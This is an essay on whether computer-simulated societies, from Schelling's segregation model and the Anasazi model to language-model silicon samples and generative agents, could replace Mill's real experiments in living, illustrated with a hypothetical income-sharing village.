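# Whether simulated societies can replace real communities as social experiments

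## Experiments in living and the proposal to simulate them

An experiment in living is a way of life that people actually adopt and whose worth can be judged by how it turns out. The idea comes from the English philosopher John Stuart Mill (1806–73), who argued that people should be free to try unusual ways of living, partly because others learn from the results. A simulated society is a computer model in which many artificial agents interact, and researchers use such models to study human groups. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, have recently made these agents much more lifelike, and companies now sell simulated populations to firms that want to predict how people will react to a decision. If the simulations became good enough, they might supply the knowledge that Mill hoped to get from real communities, without anyone having to live the experiment. Whether they could depends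 on how good the models are and on what people learn when a community tries an unusual way of living.

### Mill's argument

The second chapter of Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) defends free discussion on the grounds that people are fallible, most of their truths are half-truths, and agreement is worth little unless it comes from comparing opposed views. The third chapter applies the same premises to conduct. While people remain imperfect, it is useful for them to hold different opinions and, for the same reason, to live in different ways. Mill writes that the worth of a mode of life "should be proved practically, when any one thinks fit to try" it, where "proved" is closer to "tested" than to "demonstrated".

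Mill attaches two conditions: people must choose the new way of life at their own risk, and they must not injure others. If the 200 adults of a village agreed to pay all their earnings into one fund and draw equal shares from it, then on Mill's view nobody would have grounds to stop them, however foolish the scheme looked. If they voted to take the next village's earnings as well, others would have grounds to stop them.

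The example is close to cases that Mill discussed. In the *Principles of Political Economy* he wrote that schemes of common property have a just claim to "opportunity of trial", since people can try them on a moderate scale and at no risk to anyone else. Experience would then show how far they could replace private ownership. In his later *Chapters on Socialism*, he preferred a gradual socialism, which could begin with a select population and show what it can do, to a revolutionary kind that would replace the existing system all at once. Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2015) notes that Mill wanted successful schemes to spread by example, without coercion.

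On Mill's theory of knowledge, we would have to try the village to learn whether equal shares make for a good life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill* explains that he held that all genuine knowledge, of duty as much as of fact, comes from observation and experience. He thought deduction only draws out what the premises already contain, so no argument from first principles could settle the question.

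This does not immediately rule out simulation. Mill also wanted the young to learn the established results of human experience, and a simulation based on records of real people could count as a way to work out what those results imply. But the records may not be enough to work out what a life that nobody has yet led would be like.

The order of Mill's reasons matters for what follows. He argues first that individuality, the development of a person's own character and powers, is itself a chief ingredient of well-being. He says he could end the argument there, and continues only to show readers who do not want liberty, and would not use it, what they stand to gain from other people's freedom. He first suggests only that they "might possibly learn something". He concedes that few experiments would improve on established practice if others adopted them, but holds that every good new practice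 comes from those few. In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, he adds that the state should collect the experience gained from many trials and circulate it, so that each experimenter benefits from the others.

### What the village could teach

A social experiment such as the income-sharing village can serve three purposes, referred to here as forecasting, discovery and judgement. A simulation might be good for one and useless for another.

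Forecasting means estimating effects that somebody has already thought to ask about. With 200 members sharing income equally, a villager who earns another $100 keeps 50 cents of it. Before the village exists, an economist could ask whether villagers will work fewer hours as a result and how many of the best-paid will leave in the first year, and could say what measurement would answer each question.

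Discovery means finding effects that nobody had listed in advance. No example fits perfectly, because naming an effect adds it to the list, but suppose the villagers turned out to quarrel little about work but bitterly about holidays, and dealt with the holiday quarrels by inventing an office or custom that no founder had planned. Mill makes the general point when he discusses originality. People who lack it, he says, cannot see beforehand what it would do for them, because if they could, it would not be originality.

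Judgement means deciding whether the life is worth living. A complete record of hours, incomes and departures would not settle this. One villager may be relieved never to have to compare wages again, while another with the same share on the same street may feel smothered. Mill thought a life had to fit a person as a coat or a pair of boots does, and that a way of living that keeps one person's faculties in their best order can be a crushing burden to someone else. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson reads him as holding that people test their ideas of the good by living according to them, which would make judgement central to the experiment.

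### Three ways to simulate it

In an agent-based model, the oldest of the three techniques, the agents follow rules that the researcher writes. The standard example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which the computer scientist Joon Sung Park describes in *Simulation*, a Latent Space podcast interview. Red and blue dots sit on a grid, and a dot moves to a random new place when more than a set share of its neighbours are the other colour. Even a mild preference for one's own colour can produce a sharply divided grid. For the village, a researcher might write a rule that each agent cuts its hours by some fraction as its own reward for work falls, and watch what happens to the common fund.

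A silicon sample is a set of answers that a language model produces when a researcher prompts it to respond as many different people. Argyle and colleagues introduced the method in *Out of One, Many* (2022), where they gave GPT-3 first-person backstories with demographic details and had it answer survey questions in character. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which researchers treat each answer as one draw from the group that the persona represents and combine the draws into a population estimate. The imagined respondents need not interact, so a silicon sample is more like an opinion poll than a society. To study the village this way, a researcher would have the model answer as a thousand described people, asking each whether they would join and how hard they would then work.

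A generative agent is a language-model agent that has a described identity, a memory and plans, and acts in a simulated setting. Park and colleagues introduced it in *Generative Agents* (2023). Their software records everything the agent experiences, has the model draw broader conclusions from that record (called reflection), and retrieves a small, relevant part of it whenever the agent has to act. They put 25 agents into a game town called Smallville. In one run, which Park recounts in Sequoia Capital's *Simulating Humans at Scale*, an agent who ran a café decided to hold a Valentine's Day party and spent the day before inviting her customers. Some forgot, and one brought the agent he had a crush on. In a simulated income-sharing village, an agent could notice that a neighbour had stopped going to work, remember it the next morning, complain to a third agent, and stay at home too.

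### The case for simulating first

Park later founded Simile with two other Stanford computer scientists, Michael Bernstein and Percy Liang. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the company's $100 million funding round in February 2026. Simile's *Announcing our $100M Series A* names Index Ventures as the lead investor and invites recruits to help build a simulator "that helps society test futures before it lives them". By August the company had raised more than another $200 million at a valuation of $2 billion, and Daily Research News Online's *Funds and Two Billion Valuation for Simile* (2026) quoted its mission as simulating "all eight billion people on earth, accurately and honestly". Park told Latent Space that a simulation of that size was perhaps five or ten years away. The company's present work covers tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands of people.

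Most simulations that customers buy today are very different from Mill's experiments in living. Customers use them to test product ideas and advertising messages, or to rehearse earnings calls. But the founders are also interested in social arrangements. In *Simulation*, Liang asks how an organisation's culture would change if it allowed remote work, and how clinical culture would shift if hospitals judged physicians on their teams' results. Judging physicians this way would share credit among them, roughly as the village shares income.

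The most obvious advantage of simulation is that it saves money and time. Founding a real village takes land, savings and years of people's lives, and produces only one result. Park told Sequoia Capital that companies now test five or ten ideas at most, whereas a simulation could test a thousand ideas on a thousand different subpopulations. Simulation still depends on real people, however, and Simile gathers new data from tens of thousands of them every week. Park also expects that the largest future simulations may cost $100 million per run.

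Researchers can also rerun a simulation. Kwok (2025), in an article for Stanford's business school, describes an experiment on 61 million Facebook users on the day of the 2010 midterm elections in the United States. A reminder to vote that showed the faces of friends who had already voted brought about 340,000 more people to the polls. No one can rerun that election to try another message. The village presents a worse version of this problem. If it breaks up in its third year, the cause may have been equal shares, a bad harvest or a feud between two families, and researchers cannot tell which from a single history. In a simulation, they can restart with the same 200 villagers and change only the rule about shares. Liang therefore wants simulators to show not only what will happen next, but also what would happen if a group made a certain decision, and what would have happened if it had made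 a different one in the past.

Running a simulation a thousand times averages out the chance events inside the model, but it doesn't correct a mistake that every run shares, such as a wrong assumption about how people respond when their neighbours slack off.

Experiments on real communities can also harm people. Pilots do not train with real passengers and surgeons do not practise on real people, as Simile's *The Simulation Company* points out, yet governments and firms test decisions directly on the millions of people they affect. Mill's answer for small experiments was that volunteers accept the risk for themselves. That answer is weaker once the villagers have children, who did not volunteer. *On Liberty* holds that a person may do as he likes in his own concerns, but that his children are not simply part of those concerns, and that the state should keep watch over any power one person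 holds over another. The case for simulating first is strongest when an experiment cannot be confined to the people who chose it, as with national tax rules.

The claim that simulation harms no participant assumes that the simulated villagers feel nothing. It also does not cover harm to people outside the simulation. Simile itself warns that people could use simulators to manipulate a society as well as to help it, and a family that moves to the real village because of a wrong forecast can still lose its savings.

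### Replacing communities or screening ideas

There are two different proposals for simulating society. One would replace real communities with simulated ones and accept the results without a real trial. In the other, researchers would use simulations to screen ideas. They would simulate many possible communities, drop those that collapse, and leave it to real people to try some of the rest.

The founders themselves waver between the two. Park told Latent Space that agents can now replace human panels in the places where firms have used them, but added almost immediately that "this is not replacing human panel", because the agents are built on data from real people. Turing Post, a technology newsletter, describes the product as a screening tool for testing reactions before a live experiment. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports that in marketing research, too, the main proposals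 for silicon samples concern early stages such as pretests and pilot studies.

The two uses require very different levels of fidelity, meaning how closely a simulation matches the people it represents on a stated measure. Mill thought that few experiments would improve on existing practice, so suppose that only 10 of 1,000 proposed ways of life would. If a simulation is right nine times in ten about both good and bad proposals, it will approve 9 of the 10 good ones and 99 of the 990 bad ones.

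The simulation is excellent for screening. It cuts the number of proposals volunteers have to try from 1,000 to 108 and raises the share that are improvements from one in a hundred to one in twelve, and the trials themselves expose the failures. But it would be a disastrous replacement for trials, because a society that adopted every proposal that passed the simulation would take up eleven bad arrangements for every good one and have no trials to show which were which.

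The arithmetic also shows that the simulation rejected one good proposal. Nobody discovers an error of this kind, because the village never exists, whereas villagers find out when a proposal is wrongly approved. Losing one good proposal would be tolerable for the sake of sparing people nearly 900 failed villages if the errors were random, but they may well not be. A model that draws on records of how people have lived so far is likely to be least reliable about the proposals that least resemble those records, which are the ones from which Mill expected the most.

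If a bad result from a simulation is only advice, the villagers remain free to go ahead, and Mill could not object, since he thought it proper to offer people considerations to aid their judgement. But if a bank refused to lend, or a council refused planning permission, without a favourable simulation, the simulation would become a licensing requirement. Mill's formula is that a mode of life gets its test when anyone thinks fit to try it, which rules out requiring approval first.

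### What depends on the answer

If the strongest version of the proposal succeeded, simulations would do all three jobs as well as any real community. Mill's argument from learning would then lose much of its force. Outsiders could learn the lesson of the income-sharing village from a simulation, so they would no longer need anyone to be free to live in one.

Mill's argument from individuality would still hold. He says that a person who follows a custom merely because it is the custom makes no choice, and so gets no practice in perceiving, judging or preferring, even if the custom is good in itself and suits them. The same reasoning applies to a person who follows a simulation's recommendation merely because the simulation recommends it. Mill also imagines machines in human form that build houses, fight battles and say prayers. He holds that exchanging even the stunted men and women of his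 own day for them would be a considerable loss, however much the machines got done, because it also matters what sort of people do the work.

The argument from liberty would stand as well. If the villagers harm nobody else, they may act on their opinions at their own risk, without owing the neighbours any information in return. Mill even says that a person of ordinary sense and experience does best with his own way of arranging his life because it is his own, whether or not it is the best in itself. A perfect forecast that the village will fail would not give anyone else the right to stop the villagers, though it would give them a strong reason to reconsider.

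Outsiders can gain more than knowledge from experiments in living. Mill thought that original people keep old practices from becoming mechanical, because their example forces others to remember why they do things the old way. He also feared that people who never see a different way of life soon become unable to imagine one. Reports from a simulation might help with this, but they would probably unsettle people's habits less than neighbours who share their wages and seem happy.

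Losing the argument from learning would still matter in practice because of the audience Mill wrote it for. Suppose the village's founders ask a sceptical council for land. The councillors have no taste for communal living and don't particularly value individuality. The argument from learning gives them a reason to agree even though they expect the scheme to fail, since the district will learn something either way. A trusted simulation would remove that reason, and the founders would have to persuade the council that people may live as they choose even when nobody else stands to gain.

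## Societies built from written rules

Schelling (1971) ran the best-known agent-based model by hand, moving counters around a board. He told readers of *Dynamic Models of Segregation* that they could check his results in about ten minutes with a roll of pennies, a roll of nickels and a sheet of paper. He wanted to know how much segregation could come from people's separate choices about where to live, with no law or landlord keeping them apart.

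### Schelling's model

The simplest version puts everyone in a row. Each person belongs to one of two groups and wants at least half of their neighbours to come from their own group. A dissatisfied person moves to the nearest point that meets this demand, squeezing in between two others, without trying to predict where anyone else will go.

Suppose eight households stand in the order A B A A B A B B, and only the households next door count as neighbours. The first, second, fifth and sixth have no neighbour of their own kind. Working from the left, the first A moves past the B beside it, which gives B A A A B A B B. That B is now at the end of the row with no B beside it, so it moves past three As to join the next B, which gives A A A B B A B B. The household that was originally fifth now has a B beside it, so it stays. The A between two Bs moves left past two Bs, which gives A A A A B B B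 B.

Three moves have separated the groups completely, raising the number of matching pairs of next-door neighbours from two to six out of seven. The order A A B B A A B B would have satisfied everyone with only four matching pairs, but nobody was looking for an arrangement that suited the whole row.

Schelling's own row had 70 people, each of whom counted the four people on each side as neighbours. At first 26 were dissatisfied. After two rounds of moves everyone was content, and they had sorted themselves into six blocks of about 12. On average, 81.5 per cent of a person's neighbours came from the same group, although nobody had asked for more than half. Thirty people had no neighbours from the other group.

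The grid works in the same way, except that people can move only into empty squares. Schelling scattered 138 counters of two colours over 208 squares and treated the eight surrounding squares as the neighbourhood. Again everyone wanted at least half of their neighbours to be the same colour. In the random starting pattern, the average share of like neighbours was already close to that, at 53 per cent for one colour and 46 per cent for the other. When the moving stopped, the shares were about five-sixths and four-fifths. The colours end up more separated than anyone required because each move also changes other people's neighbourhoods. Someone who moves leaves others of the same colour with one fewer like neighbour, and may become an unwelcome neighbour somewhere else.

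In Schelling's model, how much segregation mild preferences produce depends on how mild they are. When each counter needed only about a third of its neighbours to be like it, the segregation was slight. It rose steeply as the requirement went from about 35 to 50 per cent. The common summary, that mild preferences produce sharp segregation, therefore best fits people who would be content with an even mix but will not accept being outnumbered.

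Schelling claimed less for the model than some of his admirers have. He left out organised discrimination and differences in income, and said his mechanism might rank only third, behind them. Silverman and Bryden credit him in *From artificial societies to new social science theory* with showing that socio-economic differences could not explain residential segregation, but the model cannot show this because it leaves those differences out. *The Schelling Model* (2012), an online notebook, calls the model extremely beautiful but says it has "absolutely nothing to do with" how racial segregation actually arose in America. The model does establish that segregation in a city is not, by itself, evidence that the residents wanted it.

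### Sugarscape and Long House Valley

Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell moved from modeling a single kind of decision to modeling something more like a whole society. Sugarscape, the model in their book *Growing Artificial Societies* (1996), is a grid on which sugar grows. The agents differ in how far they can see and how much sugar they burn. On each turn, an agent goes to the richest free spot it can see, gathers the sugar there and stores what it does not need. It dies if its store runs out. With added rules for trade and disease, the model produces prices, trading networks, epidemics, and a few rich agents and many poor ones.

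Sugarscape demonstrates well how much can follow from a few rules, since no one designed the inequality directly. But *The Explanatory Potential of Artificial Societies* (Grüne-Yanoff, 2009) points out that its patterns resemble real markets and migrations only very abstractly. Because the model isn't meant to reproduce the record of any particular society, no such record could show it to be wrong.

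Long House Valley in northeastern Arizona supplied such a record. Farmers whom archaeologists call the Kayenta Anasazi, ancestors of the modern Pueblo peoples, lived there until they left in about 1300. Researchers can use tree rings, pollen and sediments to estimate how much maize each hectare could have produced each year, and excavations show roughly how many households there were and where. In *Population growth and collapse in a multiagent model of the Kayenta Anasazi*, Axtell, Epstein and colleagues (2002) put artificial households into a reconstruction of the valley and ran the simulation from the year 800.

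Each household has five members, eats 800 kilograms of maize a year and can store two years' supply. If its stored grain and expected harvest will not last the coming year, it moves to the nearest free plot that can feed it, or leaves the valley if there is none. When a daughter comes of age, she founds a new household. An earlier version of the model produced far too many people, and whenever the team changed the agents to correct this, the population collapsed too soon. Axtell and colleagues therefore let households differ in lifespan and fertility, and searched for the values of eight parameters that brought the simulated population closest to the historical one.

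The simulation follows the rise and fall of the real population well. It also reproduces the clusters of settlements along the boundaries between farming zones, and their gradual shift to the north. It has too few households in the first two centuries and somewhat too many at the peak just after 1100. Its largest failure comes after 1300, when everyone left the real valley but a smaller simulated population stays in the north, where the land could still have fed it.

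Axtell and colleagues draw a useful inference from this failure: if the land could have supported people who nevertheless left, something other than hunger probably played a part. They suggest social reasons for leaving, epidemic disease, or a population too small to keep its institutions going. The model can't show which of these explanations is right because it includes none of them. A later version in the CoMSES library of computational models adds more realistic births and deaths, and migration to and from neighbouring Black Mesa.

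### Growing a pattern and explaining it

Epstein (1999), in *Agent-Based Computational Models And Generative Social Science*, had already proposed a general standard for this kind of work: "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence." To explain why incomes are unequal or why a city is segregated, a researcher must show how individual agents, following plausible rules and interacting locally, could have produced the pattern. Showing that the pattern would persist once it existed isn't enough.

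Rules must produce the pattern to explain it, but producing it makes them only a candidate explanation. Epstein gives the example of a mathematical procedure that draws a very convincing fern, but it draws the tip first, then a few outer branches, then a piece of root, which is not how real ferns grow.

Many different rules can produce much the same pattern. In one of Schelling's trials, the rule required each counter to have three neighbours of its own colour, regardless of how many it had of the other. The board ended up about as segregated as when the rule was that no counter should be outnumbered. Schelling concluded that one usually can't infer people's motives from the overall pattern. Grüne-Yanoff makes the same objection to the Anasazi model, arguing that indefinitely many other rules would reproduce the valley's history about as well.

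Later work on the model largely supports this. Gunaratne, Garibay and Dang (2018), in *Evolutionary model discovery of causal factors behind the socio-agricultural behavior*, questioned the rule that a household in trouble moves to the nearest available plot. They used a computer to evolve alternative rules from nine possible considerations, such as soil quality, last year's yield and the presence of other households, keeping the rules that best fitted the population record. In 15 of 20 searches, they found a rule that fitted the record better than the best published version of the original. One of these rules sends households to the best soil, another to the plots with the best recent harvest, and another to a different part of the valley. The best rules from all 20 searches had errors within about 10 per cent of one another.

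Gunaratne and colleagues conclude that they have falsified the original rule and that the farmers probably cared most about soil quality. Their soil rule did hold up better than the original when they varied the model's other settings slightly. But their best-fitting rules are very different from one another and fit almost equally well, so a small advantage in fit is weak evidence of how the farmers actually made decisions.

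Janssen (2009) rebuilt the model in *Understanding Artificial Anasazi* and found that its success depended on two numbers that adjust the valley's carrying capacity, meaning how many households the land could feed in a given year. If one assumes that the population equalled the carrying capacity, with no households making decisions, the fit is only modestly worse. The match is therefore mostly evidence about how much maize the valley could grow, with little about how people behaved.

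Models that fit a society's history equally well can lead to different advice. Suppose that average working hours in the income-sharing village fall from 40 a week to 30 in its first year. One modeller could reproduce that decline with villagers who work less because they keep almost none of what they earn. Another could reproduce it with villagers who ignore pay and copy their neighbours, so that a few idlers gradually pull down everyone else's hours. Both models fit the first year perfectly, but they differ on what would happen if the founders posted everyone's hours on the wall. If pay is the cause, the notice would change little, but if imitation is the cause, it could stop the decline or speed it up.

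Epstein accepts that many different sets of rules often work. In *Inverse Generative Social Science* (2023) he calls this "an embarrassment of riches, not an embarrassment", and recommends using evolutionary searches to find as many as possible. Researchers would then choose between the sets by collecting new data about individuals or running experiments on them. This is a good answer, since other sciences also have to choose between theories that fit the same facts. But it means the decisive evidence has to come from real people, not from the simulation.

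Grüne-Yanoff doubts that anyone can get such evidence. Nobody can observe the Anasazi, and living small-scale farming societies differ widely in their attitudes to sharing and cooperation. Experiments with living people would have to show that the same rules hold when settlers enter an empty valley and later during crowding, slow decline and collapse. An experimenter who tested people in all those conditions would no longer need the simulation, because the tests would already have shown what it was supposed to reveal.

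That argument would count against every attempt to replace real communities with agent-based models, because researchers would need the communities to check the rules, but it seems too strong. Engineers can simulate car crashes they have never staged because they know the laws of motion and have measured the properties of the materials, and a computer can work out the combinations. Grüne-Yanoff uses the same example to show that the Anasazi model lacks well-confirmed laws for its parts. The question is whether people have any rules that stay as fixed as the properties of steel, or learn new ones as their circumstances change.

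### Models that nobody tests

Many agent-based models, unlike the Anasazi model, have no record to match. Arnold (2013), in *What's wrong with social simulations?*, relies on a survey by Heath, Hill and Ciarallo which found that two-thirds of agent-based simulations had not had a proper empirical test. He asks that every model contribute, directly or indirectly, to understanding the real world, even if it predicts nothing, and he thinks a great many contribute nothing.

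Arnold (2009) had earlier argued, in *The Dark Side of the Force*, that a simulation can explain something only if it includes all the causally relevant factors and its results stay stable when the inputs vary within measurement error. He argued that well-known simulations of how cooperation evolves do not meet these conditions and have drawn attention away from the problems they were supposed to solve.

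A small version of the village shows why stability is hard to achieve. Five members earn $100, $80, $60, $40 and $20 a day, pool the money, and draw $60 each. Members leave if their share falls below 70 per cent of what they earn. The top earner leaves first, which cuts the share to $50, too little for the member who earns $80. That departure cuts the share to $40, and the member who earns $60 leaves as well. The two poorest members remain, with $30 each. But if members accepted a share as low as 60 per cent of their earnings, nobody would leave. A survey could easily misjudge people's tolerance by ten points, which is enough to switch the model's prediction between a stable village and the loss of most of its members.

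The demand that a model include all the relevant factors is harder to defend. No model of a society could do that, and people learned something from Schelling's model even though it leaves out most of what drives segregation. The demand makes more sense for a model meant to explain a particular case, such as why Chicago is segregated, than for one meant to show that a mechanism is possible.

Silverman and Bryden worry that people who model human society can't look at it from outside, as a biologist can look at finches, because they live in it. Modellers usually begin with a feature they already recognise, such as segregation or civil war, and write rules to reproduce it, so their ideas about how people deal with each other are in the model from the start. Silverman and Bryden would prefer models that begin without any social order and let one develop, although they concede that even the most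 open-ended models start from assumptions about how agents behave.

The worry applies especially to experiments in living. Someone who models the income-sharing village will probably write rules about effort, pay and resentment, because people in a wage economy expect those things to matter. Observers of a real village have the same expectations, but real villagers can behave in ways the observers have no category for, while simulated villagers can only follow the rules they were given.

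### Explanation, exploration and forecasting

Modellers often reply that their critics expect the wrong thing. Epstein says that his standard concerns only explanation, not prediction. Other modellers see their work as exploration. In *Capturing the representational and the experimental in the modelling of artificial societies*, Anzola (2021) describes how they compare simulations to thought experiments, or to virtual laboratories where they can try things that would be impossible or unethical with real people. He also reports that the field's main theoretical dispute is arguably whether models need to be fitted to data at all.

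This is a fair defence of Schelling, but it does little to support replacing real communities with simulations, because the founders of the village want to know what will happen if they share their incomes. Epstein argues that explanation matters for policy, since anyone who wants to change how individuals behave has to understand the mechanism. But choosing a policy on those grounds requires predicting its effects, and the prediction is only as reliable as the evidence that the modeller has found the right mechanism.

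None of the matches described so far was a forecast. Axtell and colleagues tuned their model to the same population record that it then reproduced, so its success does not show how well it would have matched years left out of the tuning. Evolutionary searches have the same limitation. *Inverse Generative Social Science* describes a search for rules of drinking behaviour that would reproduce more than three decades of alcohol consumption in New York State. The rule that fitted best was also the most complicated, with square roots nested three deep. Such a formula can fit past data closely without giving much reason to trust its predictions for the next decade.

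The village would be harder still to model, because it has no past record to fit. Any existing figures on work and pay also come from arrangements that its founders intend to change. A modeller could still forecast working hours or departures, but the founders would have no track record by which to judge the forecast.

For the village, an agent-based model is most useful for working out what follows from assumptions somebody has already made. The consequences can be unexpected. Schelling found that when the rules for one colour of counter were more demanding, that colour ended up in more crowded neighbourhoods, though no rule mentioned crowding. Similarly, a founder looking at the original shares in the five-member village could easily see one unhappy member and miss the departures that would follow. It would help to know about those departures before anyone sold a house, even if the founders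 did not trust the exact numbers. But if the rules allow members only to stay or leave, no run will show them persuading a high earner to stay by giving her the best garden.

Researchers cannot use the models to judge whether a life is worth living. Everyone in Schelling's row of 70 is content at the end, but only because he defined contentment as having enough neighbours of one's own kind. If he had defined it as having a mixed neighbourhood, the 30 people with no neighbours from the other group would have counted as discontented in the same row.

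## Language models as stand-ins for people and communities

With a language model, researchers no longer have to write the agents' rules. The model has learned from a lot of text how people talk about work, money and their neighbours, so a researcher can describe a villager in ordinary words and ask the model what she would do. A simulated villager might then offer a high earner the best garden, even though nobody had listed that option. But the researcher no longer knows what rules the agents follow. Only comparisons with real people can show whether the agents behave like them, and most of the good comparisons so far concern individuals.

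### Simulated survey respondents

Argyle and colleagues made the first silicon samples with GPT-3, aiming to match the spread of answers within a group. One way to measure the match is to count how many simulated answers would have to change for the simulated totals to equal the real ones. Suppose that of 100 real renters, 30 would join the income-sharing village, 50 would refuse and 20 are unsure, while 100 simulated renters split 36, 48 and 16. Six simulated answers would have to change, so the distance between the two groups is 6 per cent.

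*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that its small purpose-built model came within 6.1 per cent of the real answers on opinion surveys of a kind it had trained on, level with the much larger Claude Opus 5.5. On questions that the researchers held back from training, the small model was off by 4.5 per cent, while the national result, applied to every group, would have been off by 5.6 per cent. Information about the groups therefore corrected only about one answer in 100. When groups in the same country answer much alike, a simulated sample can look accurate while capturing little of the difference between them. The model got the direction of those differences right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for a statistical model that used demographic details.

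### Agents built from interviews

A demographic description fits thousands of people. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) instead simulated 1,052 specific Americans, an approach researchers often call making digital twins. Simile's three founders are among the paper's authors.

An AI interviewer spoke with each participant for about two hours about their life story and their views on social issues. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on American attitudes, took a personality test, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated the measures. The researchers put each person's interview transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person would.

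The study's best-known figure, 85 per cent, is the agents' accuracy divided by the participants' own consistency, as *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains. People easily misread it as the share of survey questions that the agents got right. Suppose a participant answers 100 questions and repeats 80 of those answers two weeks later. An agent that matches 68 of the original answers scores 68 ÷ 80, or 85 per cent. This adjustment is reasonable because an agent should not be marked down for failing to predict answers that the person does not stick to.

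The November 2026 version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 and gives the figures before division:

| Basis for predicting a person's answers | Answers matched | Divided by the person's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

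Always giving the most popular answer, with no knowledge of the individuals, would score 75 per cent (first row), so a score of 85 or 87 per cent is less impressive than it sounds. Giving agents interviews closes about half the gap between that baseline and the participants' own consistency, and giving them both interviews and surveys closes about two-thirds. Agents given only demographic details, as in most silicon samples, score barely above the baseline.

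The interviews helped partly because they revealed some of the answers. The researchers removed questions that overlapped with the interview, but the transcripts still directly contained the answers to about one question in ten and provided a basis for inferring the answers to about four more in ten. For instance, if a participant mentions being a full-time student, the model can infer that she probably has no supervisor at work. With only a fifth of the transcript, the model still matched 67.1 per cent of the answers.

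Interviews and surveys did not help the agents predict behavior in economic games, which are closer to life in the village than a questionnaire. In these games, people decide how much money to give to a stranger, trust to a partner or put into a common pool. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agents with interviews and surveys missed the participants' choices by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, while the participants differed from their own earlier choices by only 0.21. The agents also tended to choose the most profitable option more often than people do. A founder who interviewed every applicant for two hours and simulated them would learn a good deal about their opinions but very little about how much they would share.

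### Too little variety

Agents can be fairly accurate individually but misrepresent the population as a group. When Park and colleagues gave agents only demographic details, the agents' survey answers varied less than real people's, with a standard deviation 70 per cent as large. Giving the agents interview and survey data raised this to 87 per cent.

The missing variety matters most when a few unusual people can change what happens to everyone. Suppose each of the village's 200 members will leave if their income falls by more than a personal limit, and these limits follow a bell curve with an average of 40 per cent and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If a bad harvest cuts everyone's income by 20 per cent, four or five people leave. If a simulation reduces the standard deviation to 8.7 points, about two people leave, and at 7 points probably nobody does. The average limit is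 the same in all three cases, but only the real village loses enough people to worry those who stay.

The agents' opinions also fit together too neatly. Among the real participants, the average correlation between an attitude and political ideology was 0.26, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It was 0.57 among agents given demographic details, and still 0.38 among agents given interviews and surveys. A village might depend on people with unusual combinations of views. For example, a religious conservative who likes communal property could be the person who keeps two factions talking, but a simulation is likely to produce too few people like that.

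Park and colleagues also confirmed an earlier finding by Peng and colleagues that agents given only demographic details show little individuality. Such an agent agreed with its human counterpart on 61 per cent of questions, and with a generic agent that had no information about anyone on 75 per cent. With interviews and surveys added, agreement was 73 per cent with the person and 64 per cent with the generic agent. This is the best evidence that a detailed account of someone's life can make an agent resemble that person more than it resembles the model's default.

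### Predicting the results of experiments

A village founder may care more about the effect of changing a rule than about whether a simulation matches each individual. Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, tested whether simulated people respond to changes as real people do. They collected 70 survey experiments that measured 469 effects in nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants in total. They had GPT-4 simulate how such samples would answer after reading each version of the experimental material, then compared the predicted effects with the measured ones.

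GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the experiments' results and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of a group of people. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85. The correlation stayed high for studies that nobody had published or posted before GPT-4's training data ended, which makes it less likely that GPT-4 was recalling results it had read. The correlation was lower in a second set of 15 very large studies that each tested many interventions, where pooled expert forecasts did about as well as GPT-4.

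GPT-4 consistently overstated the size of the effects, by a factor of about two according to Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology. That would matter little if the village's founders only wanted to know which of five sharing rules would reduce work the least. But suppose the village needs 7,000 hours of work a week and its 200 members each work 40 hours, for a total of 8,000. If a new rule cut each person's week by four hours, the village would still have 7,200 hours. A simulation that doubled the effect would predict only 6,400 hours and wrongly forecast a shortage.

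Halving every predicted effect would correct the exaggeration only if it were always twofold. In the five experiments that Park and colleagues ran, it was typically about fivefold even for agents given interviews and surveys, and eightfold for those given demographic details. Part of this arises because the agents' answers varied too little and the researchers measured effects relative to the spread of answers. The right correction depends on the model, the information in the prompt and the experiment, and the founders could check it for a new rule only by trying the rule on people.

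Simulations are also worse at reproducing interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. *The AI interviewer* cites work by Cui and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychology experiments and reproduced 76 per cent of the main effects but only 47 per cent of the interactions. Much of what happens in a village would depend on other factors in this way. For example, equal shares might reduce effort among strangers but increase it among old friends, and a simulation that found only the average effect would mislead both groups.

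Bickley reports that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* recommends combining model predictions with data from people rather than replacing the people. Both are consistent with using simulations to choose which ideas to test with people.

### A town of 25 agents

A silicon sample, a set of survey responses that a language model generates in the role of different people, leaves out how members of a community affect one another. *Generative Agents* (2023) includes this interaction in Smallville, a simulated town whose agents can remember what other agents do.

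The software ranks an agent's memories by how recent, important and relevant they are, and puts the top ones into the language model's prompt. It stores any conclusions the model draws from the memories alongside them. The model also writes a plan for the day and breaks it into smaller steps, which are stored in the same place. After each new observation, the model decides whether the agent should continue with the plan or do something else.

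An agent in the income-sharing village might plan to cook supper for everyone and find the storeroom empty. She drops the plan and records the empty shelves. After this has happened a few times, the model generates the conclusion for her that some neighbours take more than they put in. That conclusion may come up again when another agent asks her to work late and lead her to refuse. The agent who asked then stores her refusal as a memory.

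Park's team interviewed the 25 agents after two simulated days, asking each what it knew about the others and about the town's news. The number of pairs who knew each other had grown from about 50 to 222, out of a possible 300. Agents invented acquaintances in only six of their 453 answers about whom they knew.

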